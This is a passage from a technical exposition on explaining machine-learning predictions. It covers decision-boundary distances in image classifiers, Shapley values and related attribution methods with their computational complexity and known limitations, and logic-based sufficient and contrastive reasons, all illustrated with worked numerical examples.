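A space explanation guarantees the class inside its area but not outside it, so its edge may not be the decision boundary. To get closer to the boundary, Labbaf and colleagues also fixed all but two features and looked for an explanation in the remaining two. One result linked a high risk of heart attack to greater age and lower blood pressure. They say some of these relationships resemble real-world phenomena, but doctors usually associate heart attacks with high blood pressure. Since the proof is correct about the network, this mismatch is a good reason to examine the network or its training data.

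### How close real inputs are to the boundary

Lezeau and Lotz prove a bound on how often random inputs lie near the boundary of a network with sigmoid activations. Their condition number is an input's distance from a chosen centre divided by its distance from the boundary. A high value means a relatively small change can alter the label. For a network with n inputs and one hidden layer of w units, the probability that the condition number exceeds t is at most a constant times wⁿ/t, under some technical conditions on the weights and scores. With 50 units and 13 inputs, wⁿ is already about 10²², so the bound shows that the probability eventually falls at least as fast as 1/t but gives no useful guarantee for a network of that size.

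In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) studied two large image classifiers, ResNet-50 and WideResNet-70, on CIFAR-10. They compared a normally trained version of each with an adversarially trained one, whose training included images altered to fool the network. For each of 100 correctly classified test images, they searched for the shortest change that altered the label, then for the shortest such change at right angles to the first, and so on until they had 50 directions.

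The accuracy of the networks after changes of a given length shows how close the boundary is. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the length is the ordinary distance over all 3,072 values in an image:

| Length of change | Normal training, 1st direction | Normal training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
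| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 17.3% |

A change of length 0.25, spread evenly over the image, alters each value by about 0.0045, or roughly one of the 255 steps in a standard digital image. A change that small alters nearly every label the normally trained network assigns, and the tenth direction is almost as effective as the first. The nearest counterfactual of a photograph therefore looks identical to the original, so it explains nothing to a person. Adversarial training moved the boundary several times further away and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than five percentage points. Lee and colleagues point out more generally that classifiers with similar accuracy can have very different boundaries.

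Paiton and colleagues also sampled 100 random directions in the space spanned by the directions they had found. The boundary was usually close there too, and the distance to it grew smoothly, by less with each direction they added. This is evidence against the idea that label-changing images are isolated points or lie behind narrow spikes in the boundary. The type of training affected the distances much more than the choice of network did.

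To measure curvature, they used 50 of the images and networks with a smooth activation function, because the boundary of a ReLU network is flat except at its edges. At each boundary point they calculated the principal curvatures, which describe how strongly the boundary bends in a set of perpendicular directions. Every point had both positive and negative curvatures, so the boundary bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. It bent more in directions with nearby label changes than in random ones. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, which should make a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary more accurate.

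The distances are upper bounds, since the search could have missed shorter changes. The sampling also left out boundary points with impossible pixel values, which excluded up to 60% of the directions for the normally trained network. The finding that the boundary is close still holds, because each label change the search found is real. The figures for adversarial training are less reliable as a measure of safety, because a better search might find the boundary closer than 0.5 for more of the images.

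## Explaining one prediction by dividing its score among the features

Two patients can be equally far from the decision boundary for different reasons, one because of a large tumour and the other because of a high biomarker level. An additive attribution shows the difference by giving each feature an amount. The amounts add up to the difference between the patient's score and the score of a baseline b, an input chosen for comparison:

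z(x) − z(b) = φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ

Many ways of dividing the score satisfy this equation, and they can give the same patient different amounts.

The amounts also depend on the baseline. The size-driven patient at (3, 1, 2) has a cancer score of 7.73. Lumadjeng and colleagues use the baseline (1, 1, 1), which has a score of 1.20, leaving 6.53 points to divide. The biomarker gets none of them because its level is the same in the patient and the baseline. If the biomarker-driven patient at (1, 3, 2) is the baseline instead, size gets +5.85, the biomarker gets −4.11 and irregularity gets nothing. Both divisions are correct, but they compare the patient with different baselines. If a model is trained on features rescaled to the range from 1 to 10, a baseline of all ones combines the lowest recorded value of every feature, which may not match any real case.

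### Where the division is exact

In a linear model, feature j contributes w_j · (x_j − b_j) to the score, where w_j is its weight and b_j is its baseline value. If tumour size has a weight of 0.7, a size of 3 contributes 1.4 relative to a baseline of 1. In an additive model without interactions, the contribution is f_j(x_j) − f_j(b_j). These divisions are uncontroversial because a feature's effect on the score does not depend on the other features. They hold only for the score, since a feature's effect on the probability does depend on the other features.

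A signomial term multiplies its features, but its logarithm adds them up. Taking the logarithm of t(x) = α · x₁^β₁ ⋯ xₘ^βₘ and subtracting the same expression at the baseline gives property L1:

log t(x) = log t(b) + Σ_j β_j · log(x_j / b_j)

For the size-driven patient, the size term of the cancer score rises from 0.70 at the baseline to 7.07. The term's logarithm rises by 2.31, of which size contributes 1.6 · log 3 = 1.76 and irregularity 0.8 · log 2 = 0.55. Exponentiating these contributions gives the factor by which each feature multiplies the term, 5.80 for size and 1.74 for irregularity.

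The shopping model has one term, so L1 covers its whole score. Lumadjeng and colleagues report that PVER, the ratio of page value to exit rate, contributes +0.89 in a session that the model classifies as a purchase and +0.42 in one that it does not. These amounts are on a logarithmic scale, so PVER multiplies the score by 2.4 and 1.5, respectively, relative to the baseline.

### Scores with several terms

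L1 does not extend to a score with several terms, because the logarithm of a sum is not the sum of the logarithms. Property L2 uses a straight-line approximation instead. It takes the log-gradients G_j at the baseline and assumes that they stay the same all the way to the patient:

φ_j ≈ G_j(b) · (log x_j − log b_j)

At (1, 1, 1) every power equals 1, so the log-gradients of the cancer score are 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12 for size, 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.90 for the biomarker and 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.76 for irregularity. For the size-driven patient, this attributes 1.12 · log 3 = 1.23 to size and 0.76 · log 2 = 0.53 to irregularity. The total is 1.76, about 27% of the true change of 6.53.

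| Patient | Sum of the L2 amounts | True change in the cancer score |
|---|---|---|
| No-cancer | −0.89 | −0.63 |
| Mixed | 0.82 | 1.17 |
| Size-driven | 1.76 | 6.53 |
| Biomarker-driven | 1.52 | 4.79 |

The L2 total is too low for all four patients. A term with a positive coefficient is an exponential function of the logarithms, so it curves upwards and lies above each of its tangents. L2 therefore never overestimates a score whose coefficients are all positive. Lumadjeng and colleagues illustrate the property with the mixed patient, who is close to the baseline.

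Using the log-gradients at the patient instead makes the error larger in the other direction, with a total of 16.53 for the size-driven patient. Integrated gradients, a method developed for neural networks, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, and its amounts always add up to the true change. If the line is straight in the logarithms of the features, a signomial does not even need numerical averaging. One only has to divide each term's true change in proportion to its L1 amounts:

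φ_j = Σ_k (t_k(x) − t_k(b)) · β_kj · log(x_j / b_j) / log(t_k(x) / t_k(b))

For the size-driven patient, the size term rises by 6.37, of which 4.84 comes from size and 1.53 from irregularity. The biomarker term rises by 0.16, all from irregularity. The totals are 4.84 for size and 1.69 for irregularity, which add up to 6.53. This method takes no more work than L2, so there is little reason to accept L2's error when the patient is far from the baseline.

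### The Shapley value

Another exact division starts from the baseline and changes the features to the patient's values one at a time. The result depends on the order. These are the four scores needed for the size-driven patient:

| Features changed to the patient's values | Cancer score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.20 |
| Size | 4.56 |
| Irregularity | 1.88 |
| Size and irregularity | 7.73 |

If size changes first, it adds 3.36 to the score. If it changes after irregularity, it adds 5.85, because the model multiplies the two features together. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all orders, here 4.60 for size and 1.92 for irregularity. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a game among cooperating players.

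In general, v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. With m features, the Shapley value of feature j is

φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! · (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] · (v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S))

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain j. The weight in square brackets is the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. For a given v, this is the only division that satisfies four axioms:

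- Efficiency: the amounts add up to the difference between the output with all features present and the output with none.
- Symmetry: two features that always make the same difference get the same amount.
- Null player: a feature that never makes a difference gets zero.
- Linearity: if v is a weighted sum of two functions, the amounts are the same weighted sum of their amounts.

Integrated gradients gave 4.84 and 1.69 for the same patient, which also add up to the whole change. This division uses inputs between the baseline and the patient, such as a tumour size of 2. The uniqueness result covers only divisions based on v(S), so it doesn't rule this one out. The axioms therefore don't determine which of the two divisions a doctor should prefer.

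The Shapley value also depends on the output being divided:

| Output | Baseline | Patient | Amount for size | Amount for irregularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer score | 1.20 | 7.73 | 4.60 | 1.92 |
| Logarithm of the cancer score | 0.18 | 2.04 | 1.37 | 0.49 |
| Margin | −0.20 | 7.13 | 5.09 | 2.24 |
| Probability of cancer | 0.450 | 0.999 | 0.408 | 0.141 |

On the probability scale, irregularity adds 26 percentage points if it changes first but only 2 if it changes after size, because size alone raises the probability to 98%. For a model with one score per class, the margin is the safest quantity to divide among the features, because the individual class scores are not unique.

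### What it means for a feature to be absent

A single baseline is often arbitrary, so most software compares a patient with a whole dataset. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three versions of v(S). The baseline version takes the values of the absent features from one reference input. The interventional version takes them from inputs drawn from a distribution, such as the training data, and averages the outputs. The conditional version averages only over inputs that agree with the patient on the features in S.

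The last two versions differ when features are correlated. In the earlier clinic example, the three patients have tumour size and biomarker level (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). If the score is just the tumour size, the patient at (3, 3) scores 3 and the average is 2, so there is one point to divide between the two features.

| Features present | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
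| Size | 3 | 3 |
| Biomarker | 2 | 3 |
| Both | 3 | 3 |

The interventional version gives the whole point to size. The conditional version gives half a point to each feature, because anyone who knows that the biomarker level is 3 can infer that the tumour size is 3. The model does not use the biomarker, so the conditional amounts describe the data as much as the model. The interventional version describes only the model, but like partial dependence it relies on the model's outputs for invented patients. It suits a hospital that wants to know what its formula does. The two versions agree when the features are independent.

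### Computing exact Shapley values

Applying the definition directly means evaluating the model on every set of features, which soon becomes impractical. Some families allow a shortcut. For a signomial, linearity lets one treat each term separately. Write u_j = x_j^β_j for the patient's factor in a term and a_j = b_j^β_j for the baseline's. As Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, show for sums of products in general, the amount for feature i from one term is

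φ_i = α · (u_i − a_i) · ∫₀¹ Π_{j≠i} [(1 − t) · a_j + t · u_j] dt

This follows from treating each of the other features as present with probability t, independently of the rest. The expected value of each factor is then the expression in square brackets, and independence lets us multiply the expected values. Averaging over all t from 0 to 1 reproduces the weights in Shapley's formula. For the size-driven patient's size term, the integral is the average of (1 − t) + 1.74t, which is 1.37, and 0.7 × 4.80 × 1.37 = 4.60, as before.

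The integrand is a polynomial of degree at most m − 1, so Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard method of numerical integration, computes the integral exactly from about m/2 points. To compare a patient with a dataset, one repeats the calculation for each record and averages the results. Exact Shapley values for several ECSEL terms therefore require moderate computation, although Lumadjeng and colleagues offer only the approximation in L2.

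Far fewer points are enough if a small error is acceptable, and Mohammadi and colleagues derive a bound that gives the number in advance. They tested the method on a survival model for brain tumours with 396,065 features. Exact integration needed 198,033 points and took about five minutes per patient on a graphics processor. With a permitted error of one millionth, 41 to 53 points were enough, and the calculation took 0.36 seconds. An earlier exact algorithm, in *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet, 2025), replaces the factor of an absent feature with 1, which for a signomial is the same as using a baseline of all ones.

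A similar shortcut works for trees, because a tree's output is a sum over its leaves, where each leaf's value counts only if the input passes every test leading to it. Suppose we compare a site with one baseline site at a leaf with value c. Let p be the number of features on which only the site passes the leaf's tests, and q the number on which only the baseline passes. If both fail on some feature, no mixture can reach the leaf, so the leaf contributes nothing. Otherwise, a mixture reaches the leaf exactly when it takes the p features from the site and the q features from the baseline. Averaging over orders gives each of the p features c · (p − 1)! · q! / (p + q)! and each of the q features −c · p! · (q − 1)! / (p + q)!.

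In Kumar's two-tree model of ground movement in earthquakes, a site with shallow groundwater, strong shaking and a riverbank nearby has a score of 0.7. A site with none of these has a score of −0.4. The four leaves of the tree that uses groundwater and shaking contribute as follows:

| Leaf | Value | Amount for groundwater | Amount for shaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, strong | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
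| Shallow, weak | 0.3 | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| Deep, strong | 0.05 | −0.025 | 0.025 |
| Deep, weak | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total | | 0.425 | 0.175 |

The other tree gives 0.5 to the distance from the riverbank, which brings the total to the full difference of 1.1. Computation time grows with the number of leaves and baseline sites, not with the number of sets of features. TreeSHAP, the usual software for trees, typically computes the interventional version relative to a dataset this way, in time polynomial in the model's size.

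### Where exact computation is hard

Changing the output or the meaning of "absent" can make an easy calculation hard. This table combines the results of Marzouk and colleagues with what follows from the integral formula for signomials. "Hard" means NP-hard or worse.

| Model and output | Baseline version | Interventional version | Conditional version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear score, decision tree or sum of trees | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial for independent features, hard for a dataset |
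| Signomial score | Polynomial | Polynomial for a dataset | Hard for a dataset, since linear scores are signomials |
| Label chosen by a vote of trees | Hard | Hard, even for independent features | Hard, even for independent features |
| Sigmoid network | No polynomial algorithm unless P = co-NP | Hard, even for independent features | Hard, even for independent features |

Dividing the score is easy for a sum of trees because linearity allows a separate calculation for each tree. This doesn't work when the trees vote, and Marzouk and colleagues prove that the problem is then hard by turning a logical formula with m clauses into an ensemble. Each clause gets a tree that votes 1 if the clause is true and an extra feature is on, and another m − 1 trees always vote 0. The majority is therefore 1 only if all m clauses are true and the extra feature is on. The patient has every feature on and the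 baseline has every feature off, so mixtures of the two cover every way of assigning true and false to the formula's variables. The extra feature gets a positive amount exactly when some assignment makes the formula true, and deciding whether such an assignment exists is NP-hard.

How hard Shapley values are to compute also depends on the output scale. In logistic regression, the log-odds are a linear score, so their Shapley values take one multiplication per feature. The odds are a product of exponentials, so the integral formula applies to them. Computing exact Shapley values for the probability is #P-hard in general (at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula), even when all features are independent.

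Newer results make a few more cases tractable. Marzouk and colleagues (2025) extend the polynomial-time results for trees and linear models from datasets to hidden Markov models, which can describe dependence between features. In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) prove that many processors working in parallel can compute the values for these models much faster. They also show that for binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or +1, computing the values is hard even with one hidden layer, but takes polynomial time if the width of the layers is fixed, however many layers there are. For ordinary networks, people have to rely on sampling methods such as KernelSHAP.

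### ECSEL compared with SHAP and LIME

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, generates altered copies of an input, records the model's outputs for them, and fits a linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies near the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. They estimate slopes, as G3 does, rather than dividing a score among the features, so they need not add up to any particular total.

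Lumadjeng and colleagues trained five kinds of model on the online shopping data. They ranked ECSEL's features by their exponents, following G1, and the other models' features using SHAP and LIME. The table shows how each ranking correlates with ECSEL's. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship.

| Model | SHAP method | Top three features by SHAP | SHAP time | LIME time | SHAP correlation | LIME correlation |
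|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | LinearSHAP | PVER, Month, ProductRelated | 0.1 s | 5.3 s | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Random forest | TreeSHAP | PVER, PageValues, ShopIntensity | 1.5 s | 32.0 s | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| XGBoost | TreeSHAP | PVER, Month, ShopIntensity | 0.1 s | 7.7 s | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Neural network | KernelSHAP | PVER, ProductRelated, Month | 28.5 s | 5.7 s | 0.23 | 0.18 |

ECSEL's own top three features were PVER, ShopIntensity and PageValues, and it explained the whole test set in 0.1 seconds. This was much faster than LIME or KernelSHAP, but no faster than TreeSHAP on XGBoost. XGBoost also trained faster, in 0.2 seconds compared with 5.5 for ECSEL.

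These correlations compare different models as well as different explanation methods. When ECSEL and the random forest agree, it is probably because both learned to rely on the same features. That is useful to know about the data, but it does not confirm that either explanation is correct. The low correlation with the neural network could come from the network, KernelSHAP's sampling error or the difference between an exponent and a Shapley value. ECSEL also gave seven of the 14 features an exponent of zero, so those seven are tied in its ranking.

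In a better test, which keeps the model fixed, Lumadjeng and colleagues applied both G3 and LIME to ECSEL in 200 sessions and found an average rank correlation of 0.997. G3 took 0.3 microseconds per session and LIME took 3.2 milliseconds. The agreement is good evidence that LIME recovers the slopes of a smooth function. However, the score has only one term, so the log-gradient of each feature is its exponent times the score, and G3 ranks the features in the same order in every session. The 200 sessions are therefore not 200 separate tests. The agreement also doesn't show that slopes are what a shop needs to know.

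### Weight on irrelevant features

Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang have argued since 2023 that Shapley values can mislead people about which features matter. In a recent overview, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two yes-or-no features, where all four combinations are equally likely:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
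|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the input (1, 1), the output is 1. The value x₁ = 1 guarantees this output whatever the value of x₂. In the logical sense, x₂ is irrelevant, because no minimal sufficient reason for the output contains it. Yet the Shapley value is 0 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂.

The average output is 0.75. Fixing x₁ = 1 first raises the average to 1, a gain of 0.25. Fixing x₂ = 1 first raises it to 1.25, and then fixing x₁ = 1 lowers it to 1, a loss of 0.25. The gain and the loss cancel, so x₁ gets 0. The interventional and conditional versions give the same result because the features are independent. Using the single baseline (0, 0) does not help either, because x₂ still gets more than x₁ (1 versus 0.5).

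These amounts can be defended as correct for what Shapley values measure, which is how much each feature contributes to moving the output from the average to its present value. A feature can contribute to that movement without being needed to guarantee the result. The feature x₂ does affect the model when x₁ = 0, so the null player axiom does not require its amount to be zero. Even so, many users read a value of zero as "this feature did not matter here", which would be wrong about x₁.

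Létoffé and colleagues also describe a continuous function of two real-valued features in which the only relevant feature gets 0 and the irrelevant one gets 0.5. They quote a defence of SHAP that cites its wide use and its contribution to scientific discoveries, and answer that popularity cannot establish rigour. They are right, but their examples do not show how often trained models behave like this. In a model that is monotone in every feature, such as the cancer model, the cancellation cannot happen when the patient's values are all at least as high as the baseline's, because every change then pushes the output in the same direction.

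### Scores based on sufficient reasons

Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping Shapley's formula but replacing the function v. Their v(S) is 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the example above, v is 1 for {x₁} and for both features together, so x₁ gets a score of 1 and x₂ gets 0. With this definition, a feature gets 0 exactly when it is irrelevant, and the scores no longer depend on which numbers stand for the classes.

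*Formal feature attribution* is a simpler score of the same kind. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) defines it as the share of minimal sufficient reasons that contain the feature. Suppose a diagnosis has two such reasons, size with the biomarker and size with irregularity. Formal feature attribution gives size a score of 1 and the other two features 0.5 each. The corrected Shapley values are 2/3 for size and 1/6 for each of the others. Both methods identify size as the most important feature, but neither divides the cancer score among the features or shows whether a feature pushed that score up or down.

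No polynomial-time algorithm for the exact corrected values is known, so the program nuSHAP estimates them by sampling orders of the features. For complex models it also checks sufficiency only on a sample of inputs, so a set of features that seems to guarantee the prediction may not do so outside the sample. Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's feature rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using an overlap score from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top few features. The average overlap was 0.84 for a decision tree on a dataset of iris flowers, 0.37 for logistic regression on census data and 0 for a neural network on handwritten digits. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the decision trees but fair for the larger models. The disagreement alone does not show which method is better, since the two measure different things.

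### Impossibility results

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such predictions can be as unreliable as guessing. The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference from the baseline. It is linear if, in a model without interactions, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's own function.

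Even in a model with one feature, the amount assigned to that feature doesn't determine how a small change in it affects the output. Suppose the feature is 0 at the baseline and 2 for the patient, and two models both output 0 at the baseline and 1 for the patient. The first model's output rises steadily between these points, while the second's rises to 1.5 halfway and then falls to 1. Completeness requires assigning the feature 1 in both models, but a small increase in the patient's value raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

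The theorem generalises this to any two kinds of behaviour near the patient. Suppose someone looks only at a feature's amount and decides whether the model is rising or falling there. Take the probability of recognising a rising model, in the worst case over all such models, and the same probability for falling models. The two can never add up to more than 1, which a coin flip also achieves. The proof makes two assumptions:

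- The baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question.
- The family of models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the patient with a wide choice of behaviour elsewhere.

Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition, but linear models do not. Monotone models do not meet it either, because their direction is known in advance.

Bilodeau and colleagues also study the family f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that at x = 1 the attribution and the slope differ in sign for 25% to 50% of the models. The paper's conditions don't guarantee this, because with n = 2 and a baseline fixed at 0.9, the signs differ for only about 1% of the models. The result holds if the baseline has mean zero.

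To test attributions in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They checked whether attributions could predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. This fits the theory, because both questions are about small changes near the input, which gradients measure.

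The theorem limits only what anyone can learn from the amounts alone. The suggested remedy is to test the model directly by changing the feature and recording the output. For ten features and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 evaluations detect more than 90% of the cases in which the model is sensitive, with no false alarms. A signomial doesn't need these evaluations, because G2 gives the effect of any change in a feature from the formula.

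Correlated features cause a separate problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful to the model, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on the fact that equally good models can use correlated features differently. If one model relies mainly on PageValues and another mainly on PVER, a faithful ranking must differ between them. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, but that attributions to groups of features can succeed.

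In the shopping model, shifting exponents between PageValues, ExitRates and their ratio barely affects the scores. It changes the three features' L1 amounts but hardly changes their sum. The shop can therefore rely on the amount for the three features as a group, even when the data don't determine how to divide it among them.

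## Explaining one prediction by the features that guarantee or change it

An attribution can assign most of a patient's cancer score to tumour size without showing whether the diagnosis would change if the other measurements did. Sufficient and contrastive reasons explain the label rather than the score. A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values guarantee the label, and a contrastive reason is a set of features that can change the label if their values are altered.

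### Definitions

Write κ(x) for the class of an input x, v for the input whose label needs explaining, and F for all the inputs that the features' ranges allow. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, a survey of this approach, defines both kinds of reason with quantifiers, where ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is". A set of features S is sufficient for v if

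∀x ∈ F: (x_i = v_i for every i in S) → κ(x) = κ(v)

A set C is contrastive for v if

∃x ∈ F: (x_i = v_i for every i outside C) and κ(x) ≠ κ(v)

Adding features to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient, and the set of all features is always sufficient. The informative sets are therefore the minimal ones, which stop being sufficient when they lose any feature. From here on, "reason" means a minimal sufficient set.

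A minimal reason need not have the fewest features. Suppose a hospital diagnoses cancer if the tumour is large, or if the biomarker is high and the image irregular. A patient with all three signs has two sufficient reasons, the tumour's size alone and the high biomarker together with the irregular image. Both are minimal, because neither stays sufficient if a feature is removed, but only size alone has the fewest features. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in *EXPLAINER*, treat finding a minimal reason and finding one with the fewest features as separate queries in a query language for classifiers. They prove that an earlier language, FOIL, cannot express the second query, even for decision trees.

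### The deletion algorithm

The standard way to find one sufficient reason is to remove features from the full set:

1. Fix every feature at its value in the input.
2. Free one feature, so that it can take any value in its range, along with any features already free.
3. If the class cannot change, leave the feature free. Otherwise, fix it again.
4. Do the same for each remaining feature, and return the features that are still fixed.

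Each feature needs only one test. If freeing tumour size can change the class while many other features are fixed, it can still do so when fewer are fixed, because the altered input that changed the class is still allowed.

The order in which features are tested affects the answer. In the hospital's rule, testing size first gives the biomarker and irregularity together, while testing the biomarker first gives size alone. A reversed version of the algorithm finds a contrastive reason by starting with every feature free and fixing them one at a time, keeping each one fixed only if the class can still change.

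### Testing whether the class can change

All the difficulty is in step 3, and the test depends on the family of classifier.

**Linear models.** A set of fixed features guarantees a linear model's prediction if the score still reaches the threshold when every free feature is at the end of its range that is worst for the current class. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2021) uses a grading formula whose main part is 0.3 · quiz + 0.6 · exam + 0.1 · homework. Marks run from 0 to 10, and an A requires at least 9. A student with marks of 10, 10 and 5 scores 9.5, so the score can fall by 0.5 without losing the A. Freeing homework could lower the score by 0.5, freeing the quiz by 3 and freeing the exam by 6, so the sufficient reason is the quiz and the exam. In a two-class linear model, freeing features in order of how much they could lower the score,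 smallest first, always gives a reason with the fewest features.

**Decision trees.** The class is guaranteed if every leaf with a different class has at least one condition that conflicts with a fixed feature. Marques-Silva's example is a tree for tic-tac-toe positions, with five yes-or-no features for whether X holds the centre and each corner. In one position, X holds only the bottom-right and top-right corners. The tree assigns it class 1, after a path that tests all five squares. Three leaves have class 0:

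| Conditions for reaching the leaf | Squares on which the position conflicts |
|---|---|
| No X in centre, top-left or bottom-right | Bottom-right |
| No X in centre, top-left, bottom-left or top-right; X in bottom-right | Top-right |
| No X in centre, bottom-left or top-right; X in top-left | Top-left, top-right |

A sufficient set needs at least one square from each row, and the bottom-right and top-right corners are enough. The path's conditions on the other three squares are redundant. Someone who read the path as the explanation would wrongly think the empty centre mattered.

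The same analysis can expose a bad model. Marques-Silva describes a published tree for diagnosing meningococcal meningitis without invasive tests. Its path for one group of patients includes symptoms, but living in a rural area and being over five years old are sufficient for the diagnosis, so the tree would diagnose meningitis in a rural patient over five who has no symptoms.

For a **monotone classifier**, two evaluations are enough to check whether the fixed features guarantee the class. One is of the completion with every free feature at its lowest value, and the other is of the completion with every free feature at its highest. All other completions lie between these two, so if both have the same class, every completion does.

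The cancer model is monotone, so the size-driven patient at (3, 1, 2) can serve as an example. Suppose each measurement can range from 0.5 to 3. The highest completion is always a cancer case because the patient already is one, which leaves only the lowest to check:

| Test | Lowest completion | Margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free size | (0.5, 1, 2) | −0.61 | Fix size again |
| Free the biomarker | (3, 0.5, 2) | +5.83 | Leave it free |
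| Free irregularity as well | (3, 0.5, 0.5) | −0.12 | Fix irregularity again |

A size of 3 and an irregularity of 2 therefore guarantee the diagnosis, whatever the biomarker level. If irregularity comes before the biomarker in the order, the reason is instead size and the biomarker, since the margin at (3, 1, 0.5) is +1.59.

These answers depend on the ranges assumed for the measurements, so a reason is incomplete without those ranges. If no measurement could fall below 0.6, the margin at (3, 0.6, 0.6) would be +0.99, and size alone would be sufficient.

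This test does not use the classifier's internals. Marques-Silva and colleagues compared their algorithm with Anchor, a popular tool that looks for sufficient conditions by sampling altered inputs, on 39 bankruptcy cases and 69 diabetes cases. Their algorithm called the classifier about 24 times for bankruptcy and 16 for diabetes, while Anchor called it about 1,200 and 3,000 times. The two methods gave reasons of about the same length, but Anchor's did not hold across the whole input space for 64% of the bankruptcy cases and 19% of the diabetes cases. Some of these failures may involve inputs that never occur in practice, so the percentages do not show how often Anchor would mislead a user.

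**Neural networks.** For a general ReLU network, the test uses a verifier to search for an input that agrees with v on the fixed features but has a different class. The verifier can write each unit's weighted sum as t − s, where neither number is negative and at least one is zero, so t is the unit's output. Marques-Silva gives an example with one unit and two inputs that are each 0 or 1. The sum is x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, and the class is 1 if the output is positive. The input (1, 0) therefore has class 1. With x₁ free, the verifier finds (0, 0), where t = 0 and the class changes, so x₁ stays fixed. With x₂ free, the only alternative is (1, 1), where t = 1.5 and the class is still 1, so x₂ can stay free. The sufficient reason is x₁ = 1.

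If the verifier runs out of time, one can keep the feature fixed. The result still guarantees the class, though it may include unnecessary features. According to Marques-Silva, in 2022 these methods could handle random forests with thousands of nodes but only networks with a few tens of neurons. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, write that the methods are still hard to apply to state-of-the-art models because of the computation that constraint solving requires.

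### Listing all the reasons

Fixing a set S of features guarantees the predicted class exactly when no change to the features outside S can alter that class. Every sufficient reason therefore shares at least one feature with every contrastive reason. Otherwise, some contrastive reason would contain none of the fixed features, and changing its features could change the class. Conversely, any set that shares a feature with every contrastive reason is sufficient, because the features outside it do not contain a contrastive reason.

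A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each set. The sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive reasons, and vice versa. The size-driven patient has two sufficient reasons, size with the biomarker and size with irregularity. The contrastive reasons are size alone, and the biomarker together with irregularity.

This duality gives an algorithm for listing every reason of both kinds. A SAT solver, a program that finds yes-or-no values satisfying a set of logical conditions, proposes which features to fix and which to free. If the proposal guarantees the class, the deletion algorithm shrinks the fixed features to a sufficient reason. If not, the mirror-image algorithm shrinks the free features to a contrastive one. Each discovery adds a rule that prevents the solver from leading to the same reason again:

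| Proposal | Can the class change? | Reason found | Rule for later proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix everything | No | Size and irregularity (sufficient) | Free at least one of them |
| Free irregularity | No | Size and biomarker (sufficient) | Free at least one of them |
| Free size | Yes | Size (contrastive) | Fix size |
| Free biomarker and irregularity | Yes | Biomarker and irregularity (contrastive) | Fix at least one of them |

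No proposal satisfies all four rules, so the list is complete. Completing the list takes one solver call for each reason and one more to confirm that none is left.

A related method finds a sufficient reason with the fewest features. At each step, it picks the smallest set that contains at least one feature from every contrastive set found so far. If the class can still change with those features fixed, the altered input gives another contrastive set, and the method repeats the step. It stops at the first set that guarantees the class. No sufficient reason can be smaller, because each one must also contain a feature from every contrastive set found.

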